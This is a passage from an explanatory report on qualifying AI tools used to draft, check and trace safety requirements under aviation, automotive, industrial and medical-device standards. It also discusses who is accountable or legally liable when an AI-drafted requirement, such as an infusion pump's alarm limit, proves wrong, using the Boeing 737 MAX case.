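| T2 | Helps to test or verify the design or code, so it could miss a defect but can't create one in the software | Static analysis tool |
| T3 | Produces something that can directly or indirectly contribute to the executable code | Optimizing compiler |

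EL-Sayed (2024), a specialist at the certification company UL Solutions, confirms in the presentation *IEC 61508* that the standard's current second edition lists requirements support tools in T1, provided they don't generate code. T1 tools need no qualification. The standard also doesn't require an analysis of what their errors could do, which EL-Sayed criticizes.

This made sense when a requirements tool only stored and organized what engineers had typed, but it doesn't suit a tool that writes the content. If an AI tool drafts "the pump shall ignore pressure rises that last less than 90 seconds" and the requirement reaches the baseline, a programmer will write code that waits 90 seconds. The tool's output has then indirectly contributed to the executable code, which meets the definition of T3.

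The definition and the example therefore support opposite conclusions. A vendor could fairly reply that people also write requirements in a text editor, and that the engineer who accepts a draft is its real author. That is a good argument if the engineer has traced every value, but a poor one if the engineer just clicked "accept", because the tool then generated the 90-second figure, whereas a text editor only records what the engineer types.

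T2 and T3 tools need a risk assessment and a specification or documentation of their behavior. T3 tools also need evidence, usually from validation tests, that they conform to that specification or documentation. A cautious team would treat an AI drafting tool as T3 unless someone reviews all its output.

Krauss and colleagues found the same gap with their own tool, which supports hazard analysis and passes the resulting safety requirements directly into a design model. They found no clear guidance in the industrial and railway standards for cases where nobody checks the transfer. The standards' wording suggested T1, but Krauss and colleagues recommended T2.

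Krauss and colleagues also found that most of the standards they reviewed require qualification only for tools that support software development. They reject the argument that this exempts tools used for hazard analysis or system requirements, and they recommend assessing every engineering tool used on a safety-related system. That seems right, because mistakes at those earlier stages affect everything that follows. The pump's alarm limit, for example, is a system requirement that exists before anyone has written any software.

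A draft third edition of IEC 61508 would solve part of the problem. As EL-Sayed described it in 2024, the draft has an impact class for tools that automatically transform or generate something and can introduce errors into a safety function. A tool that drafts safety requirements seems to belong in this class. The lowest class, which stays exempt, is for tools whose errors have negligible impact compared to human errors. A vendor might argue that an AI tool belongs in the lowest class because engineers also invent numbers.

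The draft also considers where the team would detect the errors:

- TD1: on the tool's direct input or output
- TD2: on data derived from it
- TD3: neither of these

A generating tool used on the most critical functions needs at least qualification level 1 with TD1, level 3 with TD2 and level 4 with TD3. An engineer who compares an AI draft with the hospital notes provides TD1. TD2 is less useful for requirements than for code, because the design and tests derived from a wrong alarm limit will be consistent with it.

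### Medical devices: validation in proportion to risk

In the United States, makers of medical devices, such as the pump team, must validate the software they use in production or in their quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company controls its work. The requirement comes from ISO 13485, including its clause 4.1.6. This international standard became part of the US device regulation on February 2, 2026. The validation effort must be proportionate to the risk.

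A day later, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance on how to do this, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which explicitly includes artificial intelligence and machine learning tools. The guidance gives no recommendations for validating software that is itself a medical device function, so an AI model inside the pump would come under other guidance. The recommendations aren't binding, but they are the clearest recent statement by a regulator among the rules discussed here. The aviation and industrial schemes date from 2010 and 2011, before engineers used language models to write requirements.

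A tool that drafts or checks the pump's requirements would probably fall under the rule, because device makers control their design work through the quality management system. However, most of FDA's examples concern factories and record-keeping, and none is about drafting requirements with a language model.

The manufacturer starts with the intended use of each software function. It then determines which failures are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely, and whether they could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If so, the function poses a "high process risk", and the manufacturer must match the amount of testing to the possible harm to the patient. FDA accepts lighter testing for everything else. Researchers have repeatedly documented drafting tools producing unsupported numbers, so this failure is clearly foreseeable.

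The FDA gives the example of software that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a mix-up shouldn't reach the patient, so the process risk isn't high. If the software also checks the materials and no qualified person does, the process risk is high, even though the ordering function is the same.

Another FDA example could mislead a pump team. In it, a company uses a cloud service for general project management, which includes taking in project requirements, planning the work and storing records. FDA classes these functions as not high risk because a failure would damage the records but wouldn't foreseeably compromise safety. That classification doesn't carry over to an AI drafting tool that proposes what a requirement should be, such as an alarm limit, even if the tool is part of the same product and appears on the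 same screen.

FDA also expects a record of the assessment. For a high-risk function, FDA's example record includes the intended use, the risk analysis, a detailed test protocol, the result of each test case, any problems found, the tester's name and a dated signature. This record covers the tool, so the team needs it in addition to the provenance record for each requirement.

### One tool, three uses

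Suppose the makers of an aircraft system, a car, an industrial machine and an infusion pump all use the same AI tool for safety requirements. Here is how three common uses would probably come out:

| Use | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It drafts requirements, and engineers verify every value and condition | No qualification | TCL1 | T1 | Not high risk |
| It checks requirements, and nobody else looks for the same defects | TQL-5, or TQL-4 for levels A and B under criterion 2 | TCL3 | T2 | High risk |
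| It creates trace links, and the team claims test coverage without opening them | TQL-5, or TQL-4 for levels A and B under criterion 2 | TCL3 | T1 by the list of examples, T2 by its effect | High risk |

Using an AI tool to check requirements can be riskier than using it to draft them. Anyone can compare a draft with its sources, but a checker's output doesn't show the defects it missed. One of FDA's typical high-risk functions is software that determines whether something is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review".

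The risk of using AI to create trace links is the easiest to underestimate. A false link never becomes part of the software, but it can make an untested requirement look tested, so a linking tool belongs with the tools that can fail to detect errors. If the team also skips its review of the test procedures because the coverage report looks complete, criterion 2 would apply. The classification under IEC 61508 is again unclear, because the standard was written with tools that store human-made links in mind.

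If engineers confirm each link by opening both items it connects, and a second person separately searches for requirements without tests, this use belongs in the first row instead.

### The strength of the review decides the result

For a tool that can introduce errors, everything in the ISO 26262 table depends on the column. The pump team's counterparts at a car company could describe their review in three ways:

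| What the team tells the assessor | Error detection it could argue for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Two engineers independently trace every value and condition to its source" | TD1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| "An engineer reads every draft" | TD2 | TCL2 |
| "An engineer reads a sample" | TD3 | TCL3 |

The tool is the same in each row, so a team that wants to avoid the expense of qualification has a strong incentive to describe its review favorably. The table, as Krauss and colleagues give it, has no numerical threshold for "high confidence".

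In the experiments on human review, developers working alone missed about half of the planted problems, which suggests that ordinary reading doesn't fit that description. Tracing values with the sources open should work better, but nobody has measured this for safety requirements.

A team could measure it with planted errors. If reviewers catch each error with probability d, the chance that they catch all n of them is

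dⁿ

With d = 0.95 and n = 59, that is just under 5 percent. So if the reviewers catch all 59 planted errors, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 95 percent of errors like these. If they miss one, they need to catch 92 out of 93 to make the same claim. This is a lot of work, but a team that can't show that its reviewers catch most errors should choose TD2 or TD3 and accept the consequences.

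Such a claim also has to stay true. If the tool doubles the number of drafts but the number of reviewers stays the same, the review that justified TD1 may no longer happen. The team should then reclassify the tool, even though it hasn't changed.

### Autonomy, impact and observability

Carsten Thomas of the university HTW Berlin and Michael Wagner of the company Edge Case have proposed a classification specifically for language models in safety engineering. Their paper *Culture Clashes* sorts uses by the model's autonomy, the impact of its use and the observability of its output. They then compare the safeguards for each kind of use with those for older engineering automation.

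Impact and observability resemble the two questions in ISO 26262. Autonomy is the addition, and it makes sense for language models, because a tool that acts on its own can build many steps on an early mistake before anyone looks. For the three uses above, the classification might look like this:

| Use | Autonomy | Impact | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting with full review | Low | High | High, because reviewers can compare each draft with its sources |
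| Checking with no second check | High | High | Low, because a miss leaves nothing to see |
| Trace links used to claim coverage | High | High | Low in a coverage report, higher if people open the links |

The impact is high in every row because all three uses involve safety requirements. A project can still change how much the tool does alone and how easily people can inspect the result. For example, an agent that drafts requirements, checks them and links them to tests overnight has more autonomy than a chatbot that drafts one requirement at a time, even if both use the same model.

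Thomas and Wagner also discuss the psychology of trust, and warn against both unwarranted rejection and over-reliance. These standards offer some protection against unwarranted rejection, because they allow many uses of an unqualified AI tool, provided that the team claims no credit for its work. For example, a safety engineer can ask an unqualified chatbot for hazards that the team may have overlooked, as long as the team does its own hazard analysis in full.

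### Why qualification evidence is hard to supply

When an AI tool needs qualification, the company that uses it is responsible. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) states that the tool's user has full responsibility and that a qualification applies only to a specific application. A vendor can help by supplying a kit of documents and test reports, but can't provide a certificate that covers every customer.

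Most of the usual evidence assumes a tool with a precise specification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that looks for errors in code by mathematical proof, lists what DO-330 would require before an aviation project could rely on it as a verification tool:

- a document that specifies what the tool should do and where its coverage ends
- a plan for verifying the tool
- a process for reporting and resolving anomalies
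- controls that make developers use the qualified version

The first item is already difficult for a drafting tool. A compiler has to conform to a language definition, but there are many acceptable ways to write the pump's alarm requirement, so a test can't compare the output with one right answer. A team could specify narrower properties, such as "every number in the draft appears in a source document". For a checker, it could specify a minimum share of defects found.

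Qualification shows that a tool meets its specification, but the specification may require little. A checker that finds a third of the defects could meet a specification that requires it to find a third. The team would then have evidence that the tool misses most defects, and would still need to do its own search.

An AI tool's output can also vary, so the tool may pass a test and fail the identical test a minute later. A compiler that translates a test program correctly once should do so again with the same version and settings. Because a single pass proves little for an AI tool, the team has to estimate its failure rate.

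Suppose the pump team wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts contain an unsupported number. The calculation is the same as for the reviewers: 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent, so the tool has to produce 299 drafts in a row with no unsupported numbers. At 5 minutes per draft, tracing them would take about 25 hours, which is feasible for a company. Passing the test is harder, because even a tool with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than required, would fail about one time in four.

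EL-Sayed uses the same statistics to show how much operating experience it takes to prove that embedded software is reliable. To support a claim of no failure in a million hours at 95 percent confidence, the software has to run for three million hours without failing. Even an AI tool with millions of users would be hard to qualify through "confidence from use", because few of those users are drafting safety requirements and nobody records how many of the tool's mistakes they overlook.

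According to EL-Sayed, IEC 61508 requires the team to qualify each new version of a support tool. EASA expects an impact analysis when a project introduces a new version or changes how it uses a tool. The ESBMC survey describes the conflict between qualification and rapid development as "acute", because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require a new qualification. ESBMC's developers know exactly what they changed, whereas a provider can retrain a language model in ways that affect every task at once, so the 299 test drafts for the old version wouldn't count for the new one.

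FDA's guidance is more flexible about this. In its cloud service example, the vendor must document the changes, tests and test results under its contract for every automatic update to the functions the manufacturer relies on. The manufacturer assesses how the update affects its intended use and does its own testing in proportion to the risk. This arrangement is workable for AI tools if the provider agrees to it. A pump maker with 50 employees may have little bargaining power with a large AI company, so it could be more realistic to use a fixed model version or run an open model on its own computers.

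Finally, the higher levels require evidence about how the developer built the tool. Krauss and colleagues note that a user can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without the developer's help, but needs it for the other levels. Nobody could easily produce a conventional design description that explains why a general-purpose language model writes "5 seconds". An AI checker or linking tool at TQL-5 is therefore conceivable, but an AI tool that writes level A requirements without independent verification would need TQL-1, which is not realistic at present.

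### Qualifying a simpler tool instead

A team can also leave the AI tool unqualified and qualify a simpler program that checks its output. Pothon describes this arrangement for code generators. One generator produces the official code and needs no qualification. A second generator and a comparison program together verify that code, and they need only TQL-5 if the team claims only that they verify the first generator's output. Without this verification, the first generator would have needed up to TQL-1.

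For requirements, the simpler program could be the script that flags numbers missing from the sources. It has a clear specification, gives the same answer every time and changes only when the team changes it, so meeting 14 objectives is manageable. But it verifies only that the numbers appear in the sources. Engineers still have to look for lost conditions, premature design choices and missing requirements, which no script can reliably detect.

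It is tempting to use a second language model as the checking tool. Pothon's conditions for treating two tools as dissimilar make this hard to justify. The team has to take measures against both tools making the same error from the same input, for example through separate development or a different technical approach, and the tools can't share code components such as libraries. Two versions of one company's model would probably fail this test. Models from different companies are a better case, but they may have learned the same habits from the same public documents, and both may think that 5 seconds is a normal alarm limit. (Pothon's paper gives his own view. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the topic too, but had difficulty reaching a consensus and decided that it was beyond the group's scope.)

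A project also gets less credit for verifying a tool's output than for qualifying the tool. A project with a qualified code generator may be able to reduce some of its later testing, but Pothon explains that one with an unqualified generator can't, even if it has verified all the code. The same logic would apply to an AI tool that drafts requirements. It can save the engineers writing time, but they can't use it as a reason to skip a later check or test.

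## Who should answer for the specification inside the project?

Even a qualified tool can produce a wrong requirement, and then somebody in the project has to explain how it got into the baseline. It is therefore important to distinguish "responsible" from "accountable", which engineers often use as synonyms. People are responsible for a task if it's their job to do it, and accountable for a result if they have to explain it afterwards, put it right and accept the consequences.

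For the pump's alarm requirement, Anna and Ben were responsible for tracing the values, and Carla is accountable for the approval. Many projects record these roles in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Several people can share the work, but usually only one is accountable, because if two people answer for a result, each can assume the other has checked it.

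An AI tool can't hold either role. Being responsible for a task includes noticing when you can't do it properly and telling someone, and nobody can count on a language model to do that. A model is even less able to be accountable. If an investigator asks why it chose 5 seconds, it will generate a plausible new explanation rather than recall the decision, and nobody can discipline it. This argument doesn't depend on whether language models understand anything, which people still dispute.

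### The case for holding the approving engineer accountable

Engineering bodies that have written about AI generally hold that engineers answer for AI-assisted work as they do for any other work. The American Society of Civil Engineers, for example, adopted a policy in July 2024 that the civil engineer must keep responsibility for a project. ASCE (2024) adds that AI can't replace the professional judgment of a licensed engineer.

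Systems engineers have a more general rule. Under INCOSE's *Code of Ethics* (2026), members accept responsibility for their "decisions, analyses, and outcomes" and promptly address errors. An older version, INCOSE's *Systems Engineering Code of Ethics*, asks them to accept responsibility for their actions and engineering results. Neither version exempts work done with a tool, but they don't explain how to apply the rule to AI drafts, and they contain no penalties. In *AI Overview and Caveats for the SE*, presented at INCOSE's symposium, Sheard (2025) listed the older duties on a slide and remarked that there was a lot to unpack with respect to AI.

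Jan Harm Retief and Francois Retief make the fullest argument for this position in the February 2026 edition of PPI SyEN. They compare the engineer to a carpenter, who answers for a table however sophisticated the tools. An engineer therefore can't explain a bad requirement by saying "the system decided." They admit the comparison has limits because a language model, unlike a saw, can frame the options and argue for one of them. In their view, this increases the burden on the people who deploy and oversee the tool.

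The Retiefs also describe how responsibility can fade without anyone giving it up. People treat a decision as a recommendation, which becomes the default and then accepted practice. To prevent this, they want engineers to be able to justify accepting a particular output. Their article is an opinion piece, and its publisher sells a workshop on using AI in systems engineering, but the argument is sound within its limits. It is less clear about how to divide the burden among the people involved with the tool.

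### An engineer who checked one document and skimmed the other

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has a Board of Ethical Review that rules on cases. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of these cases, concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor had reviewed Engineer A's drafts before retiring. Without that help, Engineer A used AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and a new AI drafting tool to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure.

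| | Report | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A's review | Checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases | Skimmed the plans and adjusted some elements to the site |
| What the client found | Uneven style, but otherwise satisfactory | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required |
| The board's ruling | Partly ethical. The checking was thorough, but Engineer A uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations | Unethical. Using the tool was acceptable, but Engineer A failed to stay in charge of its output before sealing the plans |

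The board compared the AI tool to an engineering intern and treated its use as neither an excuse nor an offense in itself. The engineer should set the constraints beforehand, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it. This is a good rule, but the comparison overrates the tool, because an intern who invents a number can usually admit it when asked.

The board's reasoning on disclosure is inconsistent. It finds in its discussion that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, but then concludes that Engineer A had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it, although it encourages engineers to consider disclosure. Within a project, the author should always tell the approving engineer which text came from an AI tool, because values in that text are the most likely to have no source.

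### What "responsible charge" means

In ruling on the plans, the board relied on responsible charge, a concept from US licensing law. A licensed engineer may seal a document only after being in responsible charge of the work, which the model law that many states draw on defines as direct control and personal supervision. According to NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, the engineer must be active from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them. Reviewing finished documents without being involved in their development isn't enough.

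That last condition rules out a common way of using AI tools. If Carla first sees drafts in her approval queue, she isn't in responsible charge by this definition, however carefully she reads them. She would have to decide beforehand which documents the tool may use and which values it must leave blank, and then direct Anna's and Ben's checks.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is stricter still in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Licensed engineers in the state must control all the data that goes into an AI tool, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. They shouldn't use AI for projects in which they aren't already competent.

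Reproducing a language model's output is best read as reaching the same requirement from the same sources, since nobody could reproduce the model's exact wording. An engineer who can't do this is only vouching for the tool when she approves the requirement. For the pump, Carla would need to be able to derive the 10 minutes from the pharmacist's limit and do the pressure calculation herself.

### Why these rules don't cover most product engineers

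Responsible charge binds licensed engineers, and most engineers who design products in the United States don't need a license. Every state exempts some kinds of work. In January 2023, Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*, counted 49 different exemptions, with an average of 13.7 per state. These are the ones that matter most for product specifications:

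| Exempt engineers | States, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Engineers in manufacturing | 38 |
| People working in defense, space or aerospace | 38 |
| Airplane manufacturers under the authority of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 36 |

Industrial companies began to lobby for exemptions from engineering licensing in 1940. Under the resulting industrial exemption, a pump maker's engineers can usually approve a safety requirement without holding a license that anyone could revoke. In Texas, according to the state's Board of Professional Engineers, employees may work on their own company's products without a license, and the board has no jurisdiction over such companies.

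Supporters of the industrial exemption argue that the company itself protects the public. ASME's *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement by the mechanical engineers' society, backs the exemption for companies that are properly insured and have adequate procedures and safeguards. The society argues that such companies have a strong interest in keeping their products safe.

NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) makes the opposing argument that somebody in the chain of decisions should have a duty to safety that overrides everything else, including the employer's wishes. Swenty and Swenty also mention the 2018 gas explosion in Lawrence, Massachusetts, which killed one person and injured 21 others. The state then ended the licensure exemption for gas companies' engineering work.

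A list of disasters can't settle this because it doesn't show how often licensed engineers prevent disasters or fail to. But in most product companies, no licensing board will ask whether Carla was really in charge of an AI-assisted specification, so the company has to define that role itself.

Washington State's *RCW 18.43.130 Excepted services* contains a useful model. It requires a corporation that practices engineering under a state certificate to name a licensed engineer and give that person "full authority to make all final engineering decisions". Naming this engineer doesn't relieve the corporation of liability. The same law exempts employees who work on their employer's ordinary business, as long as the employer has at least one licensed engineer and doesn't sell engineering services to the public. A pump maker that qualifies for the exemption could still voluntarily give a named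 licensed engineer this authority.

### The responsibility gap

One philosophical objection to the main position is that nobody controls what a learning machine will do. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this creates a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they knew enough about its behavior and could control it. The makers and users of a learning machine may meet neither condition, so blaming them seems unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

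Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, summarize later work that divides the responsibility gap into four cases: nobody is culpable, nobody can account for the outcome morally, nobody can account for it publicly, or nobody actively takes responsibility for preventing harm. Their remedy is that at least one person must have both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Their paper concerns products that contain generative AI, but this remedy also makes sense for development tools.

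For requirements, the responsibility gap is smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. No one could have predicted that the tool would write "5 seconds", but the number can't affect a patient until a person puts it into the baseline. Carla can't control what the tool writes, but she can decide whether to approve it. A draft requirement can wait weeks for her review, whereas a self-driving car acts before anyone can review its decision.

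This reply works only if the approval is a real decision. If an agent can edit the baseline, or if Carla approves 40 drafts in a morning without properly reviewing them, the gap returns. Its most likely form is the last of the four, in which everybody assumes that tracing the number is someone else's job. Levy and colleagues' division of work had this problem because it assigned nobody to compare the requirement with its source.

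### The moral crumple zone

The company also risks naming someone who had little control, which would only appear to close the gap. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. She found that people may blame a human who had only limited control over what the system did.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, notes in its description of a session with Elish that this can happen by accident or on purpose, and that the nearest human operator bears the consequences.

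Elish's cases concern people who operate automated systems, so applying the idea to an approving engineer is an extrapolation, but the position is similar. Suppose a company buys an AI tool, triples the number of drafts and keeps Carla as the only approving engineer. The company benefits from the speed, and Carla's name is on every requirement. After an accident, the record will include her approval of the wrong number but may not include her request for help.

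The phrase "human in the loop" can hide this problem because it describes a person's place in the process without establishing whether they can change the result.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. AI didn't write the specification, but the case shows how a number can change during development while people keep relying on the old one, and how hard it is to decide afterwards who should answer for it.

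The airplane has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which affects how it handles when the nose is high. Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the airflow were high, and it could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees.

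In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. The g-force condition no longer applied, so a single faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the stabilizer's position. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the stabilizer's full nose-down travel was just under 5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could use all of it. In both crashes, a false sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly.

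Knowledge of the change was uneven. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some people at the FAA knew about it, while others who needed to know said that they didn't:

| Group | Did they know about the expanded MCAS? |
|---|---|
| The Boeing engineers and managers who made the change | Yes |
| FAA flight test staff | Yes |
| Key FAA certification engineers | They said no |
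| FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed | They said no |
| Airline pilots | No, because their manuals didn't explain MCAS |

Boeing also relied on the assumption that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. But a House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing didn't share this finding with the FAA.

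US prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He hadn't designed MCAS. His job included dealing with the FAA staff who decided on pilot training, and he had asked them to leave MCAS out of the manual. In November 2016, he wrote to a colleague that MCAS was active at low speed in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Prosecutors accused him of then hiding the change. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about it and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury acquitted him of all four remaining fraud charges.

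Prosecutors also charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The company settled in January 2021 for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. After years of dispute over whether Boeing had kept to the agreement, a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request.

Forkner's case resembles a moral crumple zone in some ways, since the only person to stand trial had communicated about the function but didn't control its design. But his acquittal means only that prosecutors didn't convince a jury of criminal fraud, which doesn't prove that he did nothing wrong. The pilots are a clearer example of Elish's idea, because some early commentary blamed them for reacting badly to a function that their manuals hadn't explained.

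Licensing probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*, a guest commentary in Machine Design, says Boeing reported that its engineers saw no need for licensed engineers in aircraft design, including the 737 MAX. It also argues that exemptions encourage companies to put profit first. A licensed engineer with the final say might have objected to the single sensor. But the certification engineers also needed to know that 0.6 had become 2.5, and licensing wouldn't have ensured that. Somebody had to be responsible for the decision to change the number and for telling everyone who relied on it.

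### Accountability is fair only under certain conditions

A reasonable answer to Elish is that a company can hold an approving engineer accountable if it makes sure the engineer has enough time and information, the right competence, and the power to refuse, all of which can be checked.

**Time.** If Carla has ten hours a week for approvals and receives 150 requirements, she has four minutes for each, less than the five minutes assumed earlier for tracing a single value. At that rate, she can't control what goes into the baseline. With 40 requirements a week, she would have 15 minutes for each, which may be enough if Anna and Ben have already done the tracing.

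To answer for the specification, Carla needs the sources, the open questions and the AI tool's original output. She also needs to be told about changes. The FAA's certification engineers had the authority to object to MCAS, but that authority was of little use if they thought the system was still limited to its original 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement.

An approver needs to know the subject to tell whether a fluent answer is correct. Sheard asked three chatbots why a satellite's downlink frequencies had become mixed into its uplink, a problem whose cause she already knew. To save money, someone had stapled the layers of the antenna's thermal blankets together instead of sewing them, and the loose metal contacts had mixed the signals. ChatGPT identified the general mechanism but not the staples, and Claude and Perplexity were wrong. Sheard could grade the answers because she knew the satellite,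 but a newcomer would have had three plausible explanations.

The **power to refuse** is probably the condition that companies most often leave out. In a comment published by NSPE, a reader with experience in manufacturing wrote that engineers there often don't have the final say on whether a product leaves the plant, and that the person who does may have no engineering degree. If a manager can release a requirement that Carla has rejected, the database should record the manager as the approver. A project can also count how often its approving engineers refuse something and record what happens to them afterwards. If nobody has refused anything in a year of AI drafting, either the drafts are unusually good or the engineers can't refuse in practice.

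Engineers could use these conditions as an excuse. Almost every engineer is short of time, but "I was too busy" would be a poor defense for approving a dangerous number, because approving a requirement is itself a decision. If Carla knows that she hasn't seen the source of a value, she should refuse or escalate, and if she signs anyway, she is accountable for it. The INCOSE code supports this, since members are supposed to recognize the limits of their expertise and put public welfare above their employer's interest.

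But the person who set Carla's workload is also accountable, because both of them made a decision. An employee who refuses to take on 110 requirements a week may lose their job, and the person who set the workload knew, or should have known, how it would affect the checks.

### Assigning the duties

One way to avoid both the gap and the crumple zone is to make each person accountable for a decision they control, instead of giving everyone a vague share of the outcome. The following assignment is a proposal that hasn't been tested in practice, and a company would have to adapt it.

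| Role | Decision owned | Evidence needed | Failure answered for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement author | Which wording and values to propose | The source of every value and condition, and the raw AI output | Presenting an unsupported value as if it had a source |
| Approving engineer | Whether the requirement enters the baseline | The author's sources, the results of the checks and the open questions | Approving without that evidence, or despite an open question |
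| Independent safety assessor | Whether the hazard analysis and the checks are adequate for the possible harm | The hazard analysis, trace links and measured detection rates of reviewers | Accepting a gap that this evidence revealed |
| Tool owner | Which version of the AI tool the team may use, and for which tasks | Tests on known errors, the tool's classification and notices of changes | Releasing an untested version, or keeping quiet about a known weakness |
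| Manager who sets the workload | How many requirements the team handles and how many reviewers it has | Review capacity, the backlog and the share of silent approvals | Making the checks impossible, or overruling a refusal |
| Supplier of the AI tool | What to promise about the tool, and when to change it | Its own test results and fault reports | False claims, hidden faults, or changes that break the contract's notice rules |

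The author is the person who directs the AI tool, as in the provenance record. Without this definition, someone could say "the AI wrote it" and leave the first row empty. The author can use any tool that the tool owner allows, but has to be able to defend each value without relying on the tool.

The independent safety assessor shouldn't take over approval of the requirements, because they would later have to judge their own work. The assessor also shouldn't report to the manager who sets the workload, because that workload is one of the things they have to assess.

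The manager's row is the one companies are most likely to resist, because workload usually looks like a budget matter and rarely appears in a safety record. But the study by He and colleagues found that silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled as output grew, although nobody had told reviewers to check less. A manager who receives such figures every month can't later claim that the reviewers simply became careless.

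The tool supplier's duties are limited because it doesn't know the pump. It can't answer for an alarm limit that depends on a hospital's drugs, but it is responsible for what it tells customers, such as a claim that its checker finds most defects when its own tests show that it finds a third. A parts supplier that uses AI to write its own specification, such as the maker of the pressure sensor, needs its own author and approving engineer, and the pump maker should ask for their names.

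A company with 50 employees won't have six separate people for these roles. The tool owner can also be an author, and the assessor can come from outside for a few days. But the author and the approving engineer should be different people, and so should the manager and the assessor. The company should also name a deputy for each role, so that someone is still accountable when the person who usually holds it is on vacation.

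### A number without a source that passed review

Suppose the pump team had kept the early AI draft's rule that the pump ignores pressure rises lasting less than 90 seconds. The number has no source, but the rule looks like a comfort feature and passes review. Two years later, a patient rolls onto the tube of a pump running at 12 mL per hour, then rolls off just before the 90 seconds are up. By then the pump has pushed almost 0.3 mL into the blocked tube, and it enters the patient's vein at once. The dose is nearly twice the pharmacist's 0.15 mL limit for a sudden extra dose, and the patient is harmed.

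The approval record has Carla's name on it, and a company that wants a quick answer could stop there. Who should answer for the failure depends on what else the records show:

| What the records show | Who mainly answers, and for what |
|---|---|
| Anna entered "hospital notes" as the source, but the notes don't mention 90 seconds | Anna, for claiming a source that didn't exist |
| Anna listed "90 seconds: no source found" as an open question, and Carla approved the rule anyway | Carla, for approving it despite the question |
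| Carla had four minutes per requirement and had asked in writing for fewer, and the manager refused | The manager, for the workload, and Carla, for signing what she knew she hadn't checked |
| Tests had shown that the new model version often invented time limits, and the tool owner told nobody | The tool owner, for withholding a known weakness |
| The safety assessor saw that the rule had no link to a hazard and accepted it as a comfort feature | The assessor, for accepting the gap |
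| The supplier replaced the model without the notice that its contract required | The supplier, for the missing notice, though the team still had to trace the number |

Several rows can apply at once. Each person then answers for their own decision, and another person's failure doesn't reduce their responsibility. If Anna invented a source, that doesn't excuse a manager who left Carla no time to open it.

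A requirement can also be wrong even though everyone did their job. Suppose the 90 seconds had come from a published study of nuisance alarms, Anna and Ben had opened it, and Carla had asked a specialist, but the study had used pumps with a much stiffer tube. Carla would still have to account for the requirement by explaining the reasoning, correcting the baseline and finding every other requirement that relies on the same study, but she wouldn't deserve blame. If a company treats accountability and blame as the same thing, its engineers will learn to write records that protect themselves, and the next investigator will have less useful information.

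Whether the patient receives compensation is a separate question that usually depends on the company's legal liability, even if no employee did anything wrong.

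## Who is liable in law when a defective requirement causes harm?

The injured patient will usually claim against the pump maker. Because the claim is about the pump, it matters little at first whether Anna, Carla or the AI tool came up with the 90 seconds.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, for example because a worker fitted a cracked sensor. It has a design defect if it matches its design and the design is unsafe. A wrong requirement leads to a design defect. Every pump the company sells ignores short pressure rises, as specified, and can release a double dose. Leaving out a requirement, such as a limit on the surge of drug, also leads to a design defect. Test reports don't help the company much, because they only show that the pump meets its specification.

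The patient can sue for negligence or under strict liability. A negligence claim requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company has to pay if a defect in its product caused the harm, however careful everyone was. If the 90 seconds came from the study with the stiffer tube, a negligence claim would probably fail because the team had checked the number properly, but a strict liability claim could succeed because the pump still delivered a dangerous dose.

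### The new European rules

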